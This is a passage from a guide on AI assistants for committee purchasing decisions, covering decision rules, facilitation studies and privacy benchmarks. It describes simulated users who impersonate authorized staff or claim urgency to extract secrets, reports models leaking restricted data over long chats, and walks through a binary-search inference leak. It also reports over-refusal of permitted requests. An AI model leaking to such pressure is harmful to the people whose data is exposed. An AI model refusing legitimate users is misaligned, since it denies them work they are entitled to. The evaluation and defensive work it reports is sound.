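Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor way to catch mistakes. When Waterschoot and colleagues asked Phi4 for an explanation, its accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%. Du also cites another 2025 paper by the same team, *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, in which models recommended options without being given a rule. Their choices could resemble those of established rules even when their explanations didn't clearly match. An assistant might therefore say it "balanced everyone's needs" when it had picked the bid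 with the highest total. Members should ask for the name of the rule and the numbers so they can redo the calculation.

A more ambitious approach is to have a model choose the rule for each group. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained a small model on people's judgments of how fair and satisfying a recommendation was and whether the group would agree on it. Their system applied six rules to a group's restaurant ratings, predicted how people would judge each result, and used the rule that scored best. It chose the total-score rule for six of 16 groups and each of the other five rules at least once.

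The researchers then asked 284 people to judge recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's recommendations averaged 0.82 for fairness, against 0.61 for the best fixed rule, in which members take turns choosing. The overall difference in fairness between the methods was not statistically significant. The system's advantage was clearer in groups divided into two camps, where people judged its recommendations fairer than those of the total-score rule. Its lead on agreement was small (0.81 against 0.76 for the total-score rule), and turn-taking did slightly better on satisfaction (0.70 against 0.68).

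The judges in this study were outsiders reading about imaginary diners, but members of a buying committee care who wins. An assistant that picks the rule after seeing their scores is in effect picking the winner. If it used majority rule for one purchase and total scores for the next, the losing side would reasonably ask whether it had chosen the rule to suit the group or one of the bids.

### Asking every time or fixing a rule in advance

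One way to leave the decision with the group is to ask it each time which rule to use. The assistant would explain to the heads that total scores favor A, least misery favors B and majority rule favors C, and then let them choose. This could work well for the six friends choosing a vacation house. Once they see the alternatives, some may realize they would rather have a house everyone finds acceptable than the one they like best.

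In the software purchase, asking the same question would mostly restart the argument about the bids, as a late debate about weights would. Support would argue for total scores, and Security and Finance would outvote it and choose majority rule.

Fixing the rule before any bids arrive avoids much of this problem, because nobody knows yet which seller it will help. Members can still guess a little about which rule will favor them. Finance may expect to prefer cheaper products than its colleagues do, and a department head who is often outnumbered has a reason to argue for least misery. Knowing the rule early also gives members more time to work out how to exaggerate their preferences, and a rule that suits most purchases will sometimes be a poor fit for one. Despite these drawbacks, a company that buys regularly should still prefer a standing rule, with exceptions for cases where it is likely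 to work badly.

The right standing rule depends on whom the assistant acts for. When it acts for the company, it treats the heads' scores as evidence, and the total-score rule uses more of that evidence than the other rules. Least misery would let one unimpressed head outweigh two enthusiastic ones, which makes little sense if the aim isn't to keep the heads happy. A very low score may still signal a serious problem, so the assistant should look into the reason.

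There is a good argument for majority rule when one bid really is better for the company. Condorcet showed that if members judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if each of three heads has a 70% chance of recognizing the better of two bids, the majority has a 78.4% chance. This advantage shrinks if their judgments aren't independent, for instance because they all saw the same misleading demonstration.

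When the members are themselves the principals, other rules make more sense. Least misery suits the six friends, since any of them can stay home. The Nash product suits the five cafés in the buying cooperative, because each can keep buying its own beans and knows fairly well what that is worth.

For the company's software purchases, the standing rule could read as follows.

The assistant removes any bid that fails an agreed requirement and adds up the heads' scores for each remaining bid. It proposes the bid with the highest total unless any head scores that bid no higher than keeping the present system, or most of the heads prefer some other bid to it. In either case, the assistant reports the conflict and proposes nothing until the heads have met. If they still disagree after the meeting, the chief executive decides.

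The company could drop the exceptions for small purchases, such as printer paper, because they don't need a meeting. It should narrow the exceptions if they apply to most large purchases, because the rule would then rarely settle anything.

The heads have already seen the scores for the support software, so they can no longer choose a rule without knowing its effect. They may still be able to agree on this rule. A has the highest total, but Security and Finance both prefer C to A, so under the rule the heads would hold a meeting, and neither side would win automatically.

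## Helping members settle a disagreement

The three heads now have to meet, but the standing rule doesn't cover what they should do at the meeting. An assistant can help them find out why their scores differ and whether a seller could offer something they like more, which is a better use of the time than repeating their positions.

### How often buying groups disagree

Disagreement is normal in buying groups. Gartner (2025) surveyed 632 business buyers in August and September 2024 and found "unhealthy conflict" in 74% of buying teams. For technology purchases, Gartner (2026) put the share at 68%.

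These figures sound worse than they are because the definition is broad. In the 2025 survey, a team has unhealthy conflict if its members have conflicting objectives, disagree about the best course of action, or are overruled by a decision-maker outside the team. The three heads already meet this definition just by scoring three bids honestly.

Conflict is associated with bad results. In the 2026 study, teams with unhealthy conflict had delays three times as often and were seven times as likely to regret the purchase. In the 2025 survey, groups that reached consensus were 2.5 times as likely to report a high-quality deal. But the buyers were judging their own purchases, and those who regretted one may also have remembered more arguing. A difficult purchase could also cause both the conflict and the regret. Gartner wrote up both studies as advice for companies that sell to these groups, so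 they are better evidence that conflict is common than that it makes purchases turn out badly.

### How buying groups settle their differences

Sheth (1973), in *A Model of Industrial Buyer Behavior*, argued that conflict between departments isn't necessarily bad and that what matters most is how the group resolves it. He matched four kinds of disagreement with four methods that March and Simon had described in 1958:

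- Members who expect different things from the suppliers tend to use problem-solving. They look for more information, and often for suppliers they hadn't seriously considered.
- Members who share the same basic goals but disagree about a criterion use persuasion. They don't gather more information, but they talk more and sometimes bring in an outsider.
- Members whose goals differ bargain. Most often, one department decides this time and owes the others a favor.
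- Members who also dislike each other's way of making decisions turn to politics, including what Sheth called "back-stabbing tactics."

Sheth considered problem-solving and persuasion rational, and bargaining and politics inefficient. Unfortunately, he also thought conflict more typically came from differing goals, especially in new and expensive purchases. One reason is that companies reward purchasing agents for economy, engineers for quality and production staff for efficient scheduling, so a supplier that is good for the company may still disappoint one of them.

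In *Conflict Resolution in Organizational Buying Centers*, Lambert, Boughton and Banville (1986) interviewed 60 people at 22 American firms that had recently bought or leased a telephone system. Each person ranked nine statements by how well they described the group's discussions at three stages of the purchase. The table gives the median ranks, where a lower number means a better description.

| What the group did | Deciding to buy | Specifying the product | Choosing the supplier |
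|---|---|---|---|
| Got or analyzed more information | 2.50 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Played down differences, stressed common interests | 3.23 | 3.70 | 4.50 |
| Negotiated and bargained | 3.93 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Looked for a compromise | 4.69 | 4.21 | 4.41 |
| Brought problems into the open, even if it hurt feelings | 5.50 | 4.65 | 4.17 |
| Let members use their position or knowledge to win | 6.40 | 6.64 | 5.94 |
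| Surveyed opinion and followed the majority | 5.50 | 6.50 | 8.50 |
| Let organizational politics dominate | 7.25 | 7.07 | 6.10 |
| Followed orders from higher up | 7.87 | 8.12 | 7.64 |

This is more optimistic than Sheth's account, though people may prefer to remember analyzing information rather than playing politics. Majority rule came last when groups chose a supplier. That is compatible with Wilson and Lilien's finding that a majority model predicts purchases fairly well, since a group can choose what most members wanted without voting.

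Lambert and colleagues also had each person rate how much conflict there was in the group. Groups with more conflict relied more on confrontation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.65 depending on the stage. These correlations don't show whether conflict pushes people toward confrontation or a confrontational company creates conflict. The researchers also didn't test which methods led to better purchases.

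*Goals, Conflict, Politics, and Performance of Cross-Functional Sourcing Teams* (Franke and Foerstl, 2020) reports an experiment with 468 people working in teams that had to choose suppliers. Misaligned goals led to disagreement about the task, which then became emotional conflict and led to political behavior. The political behavior made decisions less rational and members less satisfied. This suggests that an assistant has the best chance of helping while members are still arguing about bids, before the conflict becomes personal.

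An assistant can't remove some causes of conflict. In a 1991 study of purchasing and engineering departments, Barclay found that barriers to communication, the reward system and unclear responsibilities explained a substantial part of the conflict over buying. An assistant can carry information between departments, and a mandate can make responsibilities clearer. But if Finance's bonus depends on cutting software costs, comparing features won't make it like an expensive bid. The assistant can only point this out to the chief executive, who can change the bonus.

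### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Before the meeting, the assistant should use Sheth's scheme to work out whether the department heads disagree about facts, criteria (what should count in the choice) or interests (what each department stands to gain or lose). It can do this by asking each head a few questions separately.

| Members may differ on | A question to ask | What to do about it |
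|---|---|---|
| Facts | What will bid A cost over three years? | Check the contract, run a trial or ask the seller |
| Criteria | If everyone accepted that figure, would your scores change? | Have each head explain how their criterion serves the company |
| Interests | Would your scores change if another department paid? | Look for different terms or a better bid |

Suppose the head of Support triples A's first-year price and answers that it will cost $180,000, while the head of Finance reads the contract and answers $216,000. They disagree about a fact, and the contract settles it. If Support accepts the higher figure and still gives A a 10, they also disagree about whether faster replies to customers are worth the extra $36,000. If Finance says it would like A much better with Support paying the increase, part of the disagreement is about budgets and has little to do with software.

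Most real disagreements mix all three, so the assistant should take them in an order that leaves as little as possible for the combining rule to settle:

1. Write down what the heads already agree on.
2. Get the missing facts and give every head the same answers.
3. Ask each head what change would most improve the bid they like least, and find out whether the seller will make it.
4. Have the heads score every remaining bid again in private, with reasons.
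5. Apply the rule they agreed on.

The rule comes last because the heads can use it only to choose among bids the company already has. If they apply it on the first day, they may spend a week arguing over A and C when they could have gotten a better bid than either with a phone call. For a minor purchase like printer paper, the company can go straight to step 5.

Sheth was probably too critical of bargaining. If Support accepts a one-year contract so that Finance will accept a product Support likes, the company may get a good deal with less risk. But if Finance accepts A because Support has agreed to drop its request for two more employees, the company decides neither the purchase nor the hiring on its merits. Since the assistant acts for the company, it should help the heads trade terms within the purchase and suggest that they take unrelated trades to the chief executive.

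### A better version of bid C

When the assistant asks about the least-liked bids, Support says it gave C a 3 because agents couldn't answer customers from their phones. The purchasing officer raises this with C's seller, who adds a mobile app at no extra charge. After some agents have tried the app, Support raises its score to 7. Security checks how the app stores customer data and keeps its score at 9. Finance stays at 6.

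| Rule | A | B | Revised C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| Least misery (lowest score) | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The revised bid wins under all three rules, and under the Nash product with either set of fallback scores used earlier, so the heads no longer need to agree on which rule is best. Support gave C a 7, but any score above 5 would have put it ahead of A on total score and ahead of B on least misery.

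Support still prefers A by three points, but the change has made the disagreement matter less. With the original bids, C won only if Support's weight fell below about 0.71. Now A wins only if Support's weight rises above about 1.67, with the other two weights at 1.

The company should give the other sellers the same chance to improve their offers. In this example, the seller of A refuses to fix its price. If it had agreed, and Finance had raised its score for A from 2 to 4, A and C would have tied at 22, though C would still have won under least misery and majority rule. The purchasing officer should ask sellers about the product without revealing which member objects, since a seller could exploit that information. The contract has to include the app, because Support gave its 7 to a product that has one.

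Some disputes are harder to settle. If Support disliked C because its whole design made long queues hard to manage, the seller couldn't fix that in a week.

### What happens when an AI model runs the discussion

The assistant could do all this between meetings and leave the meeting to the heads. It could also join the meeting as a facilitator, guiding the discussion without having a vote. Three research groups published tests of language models in roughly this role in 2026.

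In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among charities. Members each proposed a split, chatted online as a group for five minutes, and then proposed a split again. One of the paper's two studies, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The other, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that mostly summarized, one that questioned weak reasoning and hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

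Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, gave groups of three a policy to discuss, money to divide and a charity to agree on. For 432 people, an AI facilitator followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. For another 462, it followed 53 rules that an AI model had derived from the earlier groups' conversations.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the setting closest to a buying committee. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior," to choose a contractor and a new team leader. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and juniors believed the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups,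 the AI only raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own ideas.

#### Effects on what groups decided

None of the facilitators clearly improved the results. In the charity study, groups with a facilitator didn't reach significantly more agreement than groups without one. There was little room for improvement, since members had the same information and mostly agreed by the end anyway.

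The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator did, and groups with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but it is a good reason for an assistant to be careful with summaries. An assistant that repeats Finance's "2 out of 10" three times and Security's 8 once has changed the discussion, even if it reports both scores accurately.

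Facilitation also didn't make people participate more equally. In the larger charity study, members sent about 14 messages per discussion with a facilitator and 15 without one, and the gap between talkative and quiet members stayed about the same.

The facilitator with the learned rules took 25% fewer turns than the one it replaced, and outcomes didn't change significantly. Of its groups, 84% agreed unanimously on a charity, down from 88%, and 77% agreed on a valid division of the money, down from 85%. These drops could easily be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out a small loss.

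In the Korean groups, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preferences. Juniors typed more text when the AI passed on their private messages, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and most groups still chose what the seniors preferred.

#### Effects on how people felt

Participants in the larger charity study tended to prefer having a facilitator, and many said that it included everybody. Yet when they rated each discussion on a five-point scale, they felt about as well heard without a facilitator (4.5) as with one (4.4). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion." A company that judged its assistant by a satisfaction survey could easily miss both this illusion and the shift in the money.

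A facilitator that speaks less seems to help somewhat. With the quieter facilitator, the average rating for friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 out of 5, and people felt slightly more comfortable speaking. However, Liu and colleagues compared two separate studies without randomly assigning people between them, and neither study included groups with no facilitator.

Lee and colleagues found the largest effects. On a seven-point scale, juniors rated the experience 3.79 without AI and 4.92 when the AI raised its own counterarguments. When it also passed on their private messages, the rating was 2.92, and their sense that it was safe to disagree fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.17.

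The interviews suggest why. Seniors didn't take the AI very seriously. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when the ignored argument was the AI's own, but when it was the junior's, the junior watched three senior colleagues dismiss it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the ratings are rough, but the explanation is convincing. To help the engineer disagree with three department heads, an assistant should help write the message and let the engineer decide whether to send it.

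These experiments used fairly small or older models, so a current model might run a better discussion. They also didn't test what an assistant is probably best at, such as reading a contract or asking a seller for a mobile app. Parisi and colleagues expect that facilitation may help more when members have different information or real conflicts of interest, as the three heads do. For now, the assistant should do most of its work before the meeting and say little during it. When it does speak, it should ask questions and not suggest numbers, a rule the quieter facilitator also followed.

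### How the order of questions can decide the purchase

Whoever runs a meeting decides what comes up first, and this can change the result even if every question is fair. The economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine tested this on their own flying club, which was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and what kinds. They helped design an order of votes that should lead to the fleet they had in mind, and the club chose that fleet. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they didn't yet know how wide that range of circumstances was.

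Groups are especially open to this when they narrow a long list before making the final choice. Levine and Plott's *Agenda Influence and its Implications* describes this two-step method as common, and buying committees often use it.

An assistant could steer the three heads by accident. Suppose it goes through the original bids one at a time, asks whether the heads can accept each one, and stops as soon as two of them say yes. If a head accepts any bid they scored 5 or higher, Support and Security would accept A, Security and Finance would accept C, and all three would accept B. So whichever bid the assistant mentions first wins. Revising C wouldn't help, because if the assistant started with A, the meeting would end before anyone got to C.

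Showing the heads all the remaining bids at once is safer. The topics still need some order, and if price comes first, Finance's objection to A will probably influence the rest of the meeting. The assistant can send the agenda a day early, let any head change it, and record who changed it. When it summarizes, it should report every head's position or none.

### Recognizing false agreement

A meeting can also end too soon. In false agreement, people say yes in public while privately disagreeing, or they say yes to different things. Several signs are worth watching for:

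- The group agrees soon after its most powerful member speaks.
- Members keep repeating that they agree but offer no new evidence.
- Somebody's score rises a lot and they can't give a reason.
- An objection disappears from the discussion although nobody has answered it.
- Members describe the decision differently. For example, Support thinks the mobile app is in the contract, while Finance thinks the seller has promised to "look into it."

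AI facilitators have so far questioned agreement either too much or too little. In the charity study, the questioning facilitator's most common reason for stepping in was premature or unexplained agreement, with 636 cases in 225 discussions, although these groups really did agree about most things. The quieter facilitator in the study by Liu and colleagues sometimes accepted quick agreement that deserved another question.

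Lee and colleagues suggest having the AI ask a question just before the vote, such as which risk the favored option would increase and how the group would manage it. They also suggest requiring a short reply from everyone so that the group can't ignore the question. This lets the assistant raise doubts without singling anyone out. In the software purchase, it could then ask each head to write one sentence about what the company is buying and to score the bids one last time in private.

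If a head said yes to C in the meeting but gives it a 2 in private, the assistant should ask them about the difference and offer to help them raise their objection with the others. It shouldn't present the objection as its own idea. If the private scores match what the heads said in the meeting, and all three describe the same contract, it doesn't matter that they agreed in five minutes.

### When to hand the decision to a person

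Some disagreements survive all of this. An assistant never gets tired of a discussion, so it needs clear instructions about when to stop helping and refer the matter to a named person, who under this mandate is the chief executive. It should do so in any of these cases:

- The heads agree on the facts, no seller will improve a bid, and another meeting has produced no new arguments.
- The heads disagree about who has the authority to decide something.
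- The argument has become personal.
- Somebody reports a possible violation of the law or of company policy.
- Further delay would decide the matter by itself, for example because the contract for the old system renews automatically on June 30.

The assistant shouldn't refer every argument to the chief executive. In Gartner's 2026 study, purchases led by the chief information officer were 2.2 times as likely to produce a high-quality deal as purchases led by the chief executive. That figure concerns who leads a purchase rather than who breaks a tie, but it gives some reason to bring in the chief executive late. The heads also know more about the software than the chief executive does, and they may stop trying to agree if they expect someone else to decide.

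The mandate should also name a deputy, so that the assistant doesn't add to the delay by referring a dispute to someone who has left. Gartner reports that among technology purchases with unhealthy conflict, the buying team's leadership changed in 49% and the person accountable for the project's goals changed in 42%.

When it hands the matter over, the assistant should send a short note that all three heads have checked. If the seller of C had refused to add the mobile app, the note might read:

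> The heads of support, security and finance have met twice and cannot agree on a bid. All three accept that A would cost $216,000 over three years and that A and C both meet the security requirements. Support prefers A because C does not let agents answer customers from their phones. Security and Finance prefer C, Finance mainly because A's price rises in the second year. A has the highest total score. Neither seller will change its offer. The contract for the old system renews on June 30 unless the company cancels it. Each head has approved the description of their view. The assistant has not recommended a bid.

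The chief executive can decide from this note or ask the heads for more. If the chief executive asks which bid the assistant would choose, the assistant should say which combining rule its answer depends on, and the heads should be able to see that answer too.

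## Handling conflicting instructions and private information

The support agents have been trying the software from bid A for a month, and the free trial ends on Friday. Finance has told the assistant to let it end. On Wednesday, Support tells the assistant to extend it by two weeks, which would cost $3,000. Finance has also told the assistant in confidence that the company can spend up to $230,000 on the software over three years. Company policy doesn't let Support see that figure.

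The assistant can follow only one of the two instructions about the trial, but it can tell everyone about both. The budget ceiling is harder to handle because the assistant has to keep it from Support while still advising them.

### Two orders about one trial

The assistant should first check that the orders really conflict. Finance may object only to paying, and the seller might extend the trial for free. If they do conflict, the mandate and company policy determine whose order counts. Here Finance has to approve the $3,000, so its order stands unless Finance or the chief executive changes it. The assistant could then write to Support:

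> Finance has asked for the trial of Bid A to end on Friday, so I have not extended it. An extension would cost $3,000, which Finance would have to approve. I can send Finance your reasons today. The purchasing officer can ask the seller to keep the test data in case the trial resumes.

Support now knows that a competing order exists, who gave it and how to challenge it, and has two days left to do so. If the assistant had quietly ignored the request, Support would have found out when the agents couldn't log in. Keeping the test data also makes the decision easier to reverse.

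If finance has a private reason for ending the trial, the assistant can report the instruction and leave out the reason, but it shouldn't give a false one, such as claiming that the seller refused.

### Private channels and shared channels

A company can avoid many secrets by giving the committee one shared channel, where every member reads every message. But then the assistant can't collect scores before the members influence each other, or ask someone privately whether they really agree. With private channels it can do both, but it has to keep track of who may know what. The company could also give each member a separate assistant that holds only that member's information.

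*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) compared a single assistant that held everyone's information with separate assistants that could message each other. It used 265 workplace tasks, such as assigning work or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Each task included facts the assistant needed and facts it should leave out. All eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had strong instructions to protect privacy.

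On average, the single assistant included 36.8% of the facts it should have left out of its task summary, and the separate assistants included 19.0%. These rates count a fact if it appeared in any of three runs, so the rates for one run would be lower. But the separate assistants gathered only about 57% of the facts they needed, compared with 96% for the single assistant.

When GPT-5.6 Sol served everyone, it almost never revealed personal facts with no bearing on the task (0.2% of the time). It revealed private details attached to a useful fact 35.7% of the time and facts that merely looked relevant 42.9% of the time. A budget ceiling is highly relevant to a purchase, so a model is probably more likely to reveal it than somebody's medical appointment.

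Giving separate GPT-5.6 Sol assistants a shared memory helped them gather more of the facts they needed and send each other fewer messages. But it also raised the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person's assistant from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

The rules for lawyers with joint clients are a poor model for a policy on secrets. *Chapter 5 Joint Clients* calls the American Bar Association's version confusing because it advises lawyers to warn joint clients about the lack of secrecy, then seems to require lawyers to keep one client's secret from the others. An assistant with an equally vague policy could be obliged both to share the ceiling and to hide it.

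Since the assistant acts for the company, the company can choose a clearer arrangement. It should keep instructions, prices and contract terms in a shared record, and use private channels for scores and the few facts that policy restricts. For each private fact, the company also has to say whether the assistant may use it without disclosing it.

| Information | Who may see it | What the assistant may do with it |
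|---|---|---|
| Finance's order to end the trial | All three heads | Follow it and tell Support about it |
| Each head's first scores | Only that head, until scoring closes | Add them up after scoring closes |
| The budget ceiling | Finance and the chief executive | Warn Finance if a proposal exceeds it |
| A coming hiring freeze | Finance | Nothing |

If the assistant isn't allowed to use a fact, it is better not to store it. Finance, for example, should tell the assistant about a hiring freeze only if there is a reason to.

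The mandate already requires the assistant to explain who may see a message before a member confides in it. To do so, it could show each head this notice:

> The assistant works for the company. All three heads can read the instructions you give it. Your scores stay private until everyone has answered. If you want to tell it something else in confidence, you can first ask who would be able to see it. The assistant's advice may sometimes reflect information it cannot share with you.

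The last sentence is uncomfortable, but leaving it out would give Support a false idea of the advice it is getting.

### What Muses-Bench measures

Writing these rules down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Yang and colleagues used Muses-Bench, a test with three tasks, to measure how well their 26 models followed them.

In the first task, between two and ten users send requests, and the model must follow the user with more authority when requests conflict. One score measures whether the model accepts the right requests:

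$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{requests correctly accepted}}{\text{requests accepted} + \text{requests it should have accepted}}$$

Suppose the assistant should accept four requests, but it accepts only three of them and wrongly accepts Support's request to extend the trial. It scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75, or 75 out of 100. A second score measures how well the model carries out instructions by counting the checkable requirements its answer meets, such as a word limit.

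In the second task, the model must protect restricted information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users ask for the information over up to ten rounds. Some falsely claim to have permission, say the matter is urgent, or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who get no restricted information, and the usefulness score is the share of authorized users who get exactly what they asked for. A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for usefulness.

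The third task is to schedule a meeting. The model succeeds if it finds a time that fits the stated constraints of everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 cases, some constraints are revealed only if the model asks.

The table shows results for nine of the models.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
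| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

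The other 17 were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.5-Air, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were not among them, and newer models may score differently from older ones.

Muses-Bench tests only whether a model follows a policy set in advance, so a model could score 100 on everything and still be bad at weighing the three heads' preferences fairly.

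### How the models did

Models lost accuracy when users' requests conflicted, some much more than others. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2 to 91.2, GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2 to 86.8, and Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4 to 82.0. Among the older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62.

The conflict itself may not explain the whole drop, because the requests in the conflict cases were probably harder for some models to carry out even on their own. In a check on four older models, Yang and colleagues showed each model only one user's request, so there was no conflict to resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 66.5 on requests from the conflict cases, compared with 87.3 on requests from the cases without conflict. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Qwen3-30B showed none.

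Job titles can also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues gave junior employees the most authority and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, though the scores of the other three models in this check hardly changed. A model with this weakness might ignore the purchasing officer on procedure because the department heads outrank her.

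Many models traded usefulness for privacy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness. An assistant like that might over-refuse, for example by declining four times out of ten to tell Finance its own budget ceiling. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for usefulness (84.1) but lower for privacy (91.1). GLM-5.3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both, so the trade-off doesn't have to be this large.

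A company that tests its assistant with one committee member at a time may misjudge how it will behave with the whole committee. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorized users when each used it alone, compared with 60.3% when others were present. But it also leaked restricted information in 32% of the cases where an attacker used it alone, and in none where others were present.

Privacy scores also fell during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 97 to 82 by the fifth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorized request but later revealed the secret session ID, while still insisting that the user couldn't have access. Support may well ask about the budget in several ways over a few weeks, so passing a single test question is weak evidence that the assistant will keep it private.

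Scheduling was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 had the best success rate, at 80.1%. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when everyone stated their constraints at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for them. Llama 3 70B once announced a 10:30 meeting after a participant had said he could come only at 11:00 or 14:00.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of separate people. The four older models did 15 to 32 points better when one organizer answered for everybody, using the same calendars. Using a weaker model to play the participants lowered success by 3 to 28 points, so 80.1% shouldn't be read as a fixed limit on what models can do.

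Yang and colleagues tried to help the four older models by adding to the prompt a register of every user's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy in the conflict cases rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be chance. Because the effect varied by model, a company would have to test whether a clear written policy helps its own.

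### Harness-MU: checks before and after the model writes

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves some of these rules from the prompt into the software around the model. The system has four parts.

1. The Gatekeeper is ordinary software that runs before the model writes anything. It looks up each member's authority and which restricted items that member may see. Support's record would not include the budget ceiling.
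2. The Mediator plans how to treat each member. It might grant Finance's request to see the ceiling, and decline the same request from Support while offering other help. When instructions conflict, it marks each one to follow, follow in part or defer. The Mediator is itself a language model working from a prompt, although its instructions forbid it to change anyone's permissions.
3. The Workers are separate model calls that write the replies, one for each member. A Worker doesn't see other members' conversations, so Support can't slip an instruction into Finance's.
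4. The ComplianceChecker is ordinary software that runs after the model has written a reply. It searches the reply for restricted text and, if it finds any that the member may not see, replaces the whole reply with a fixed refusal. It also tests whether the reply meets checkable instructions, and sends failures back for revision.

Fan and colleagues tested the system on the first two tasks in Muses-Bench, but not on scheduling. The table shows scores without and with Harness-MU.

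| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Accuracy when instructions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

Fan and colleagues also scored the replies before the ComplianceChecker ran, to measure its contribution. At that point, DeepSeek's privacy score was 93.2, compared with 92.6 without Harness-MU, and Gemini's was 93.9, compared with 94.0 without it. Almost all of the privacy gain for these two models therefore came from the ComplianceChecker, a simple text search run at the end.

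The usefulness gains came from the earlier parts, since the ComplianceChecker never blocked a reply to an authorized user. Most of the gain in following instructions also came from those parts. They raised Gemini's accuracy in conflict cases from 58.1 to 89.3, and revisions prompted by the ComplianceChecker added another 3.0 points.

The perfect privacy scores do not rule out that an unauthorized user could learn private information. Fan and colleagues counted a leak when a reply to an unauthorized user contained restricted text, and the ComplianceChecker removes exactly those replies, so a score of 100 shows only that its search for that text worked.

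It is also odd that the search still had anything to remove, since a Worker can't reveal information it never received. Fan and colleagues say that the Workers' prompts repeat parts of the task, policy and resource context, so some restricted material may have reached Workers that had no use for it. Withholding that material from them would be safer than searching for it afterward.

Harness-MU also needs much more computing. With DeepSeek, an average case used about 51 model calls instead of six and about five times as much text. It still finished slightly faster, in 131 seconds instead of 148, because the Workers run at the same time.

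### Secrets that the advice gives away

A text search for "$230,000" would miss "two hundred thirty thousand" or "$14,000 more than bid A." Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised wording and indirect leaks can get past their search. The search could also block too much. If a seller happened to quote $230,000 for a larger package, the search would hide that quote from Support. Such mistakes would have been unlikely in their tests because the secrets in Muses-Bench are things like passwords and keys, which rarely appear by coincidence.

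A secret can also get out without appearing in any form. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, includes leaks by inference, in which somebody works out a fact that the agent never states. Suppose Support guesses that the ceiling is between $200,000 and $264,000 and asks whether various packages would fit the budget. If the assistant answers each question honestly with yes or no, Support can halve the range every time:

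| Price Support asks about | Answer | Ceiling must be |
|---|---|---|
| $232,000 | No | $200,000 to $232,000 |
| $216,000 | Yes | $216,000 to $232,000 |
| $224,000 | Yes | $224,000 to $232,000 |
| $228,000 | Yes | $228,000 to $232,000 |
| $230,000 | Yes | $230,000 to $232,000 |
| $231,000 | No | $230,000 to $231,000 |

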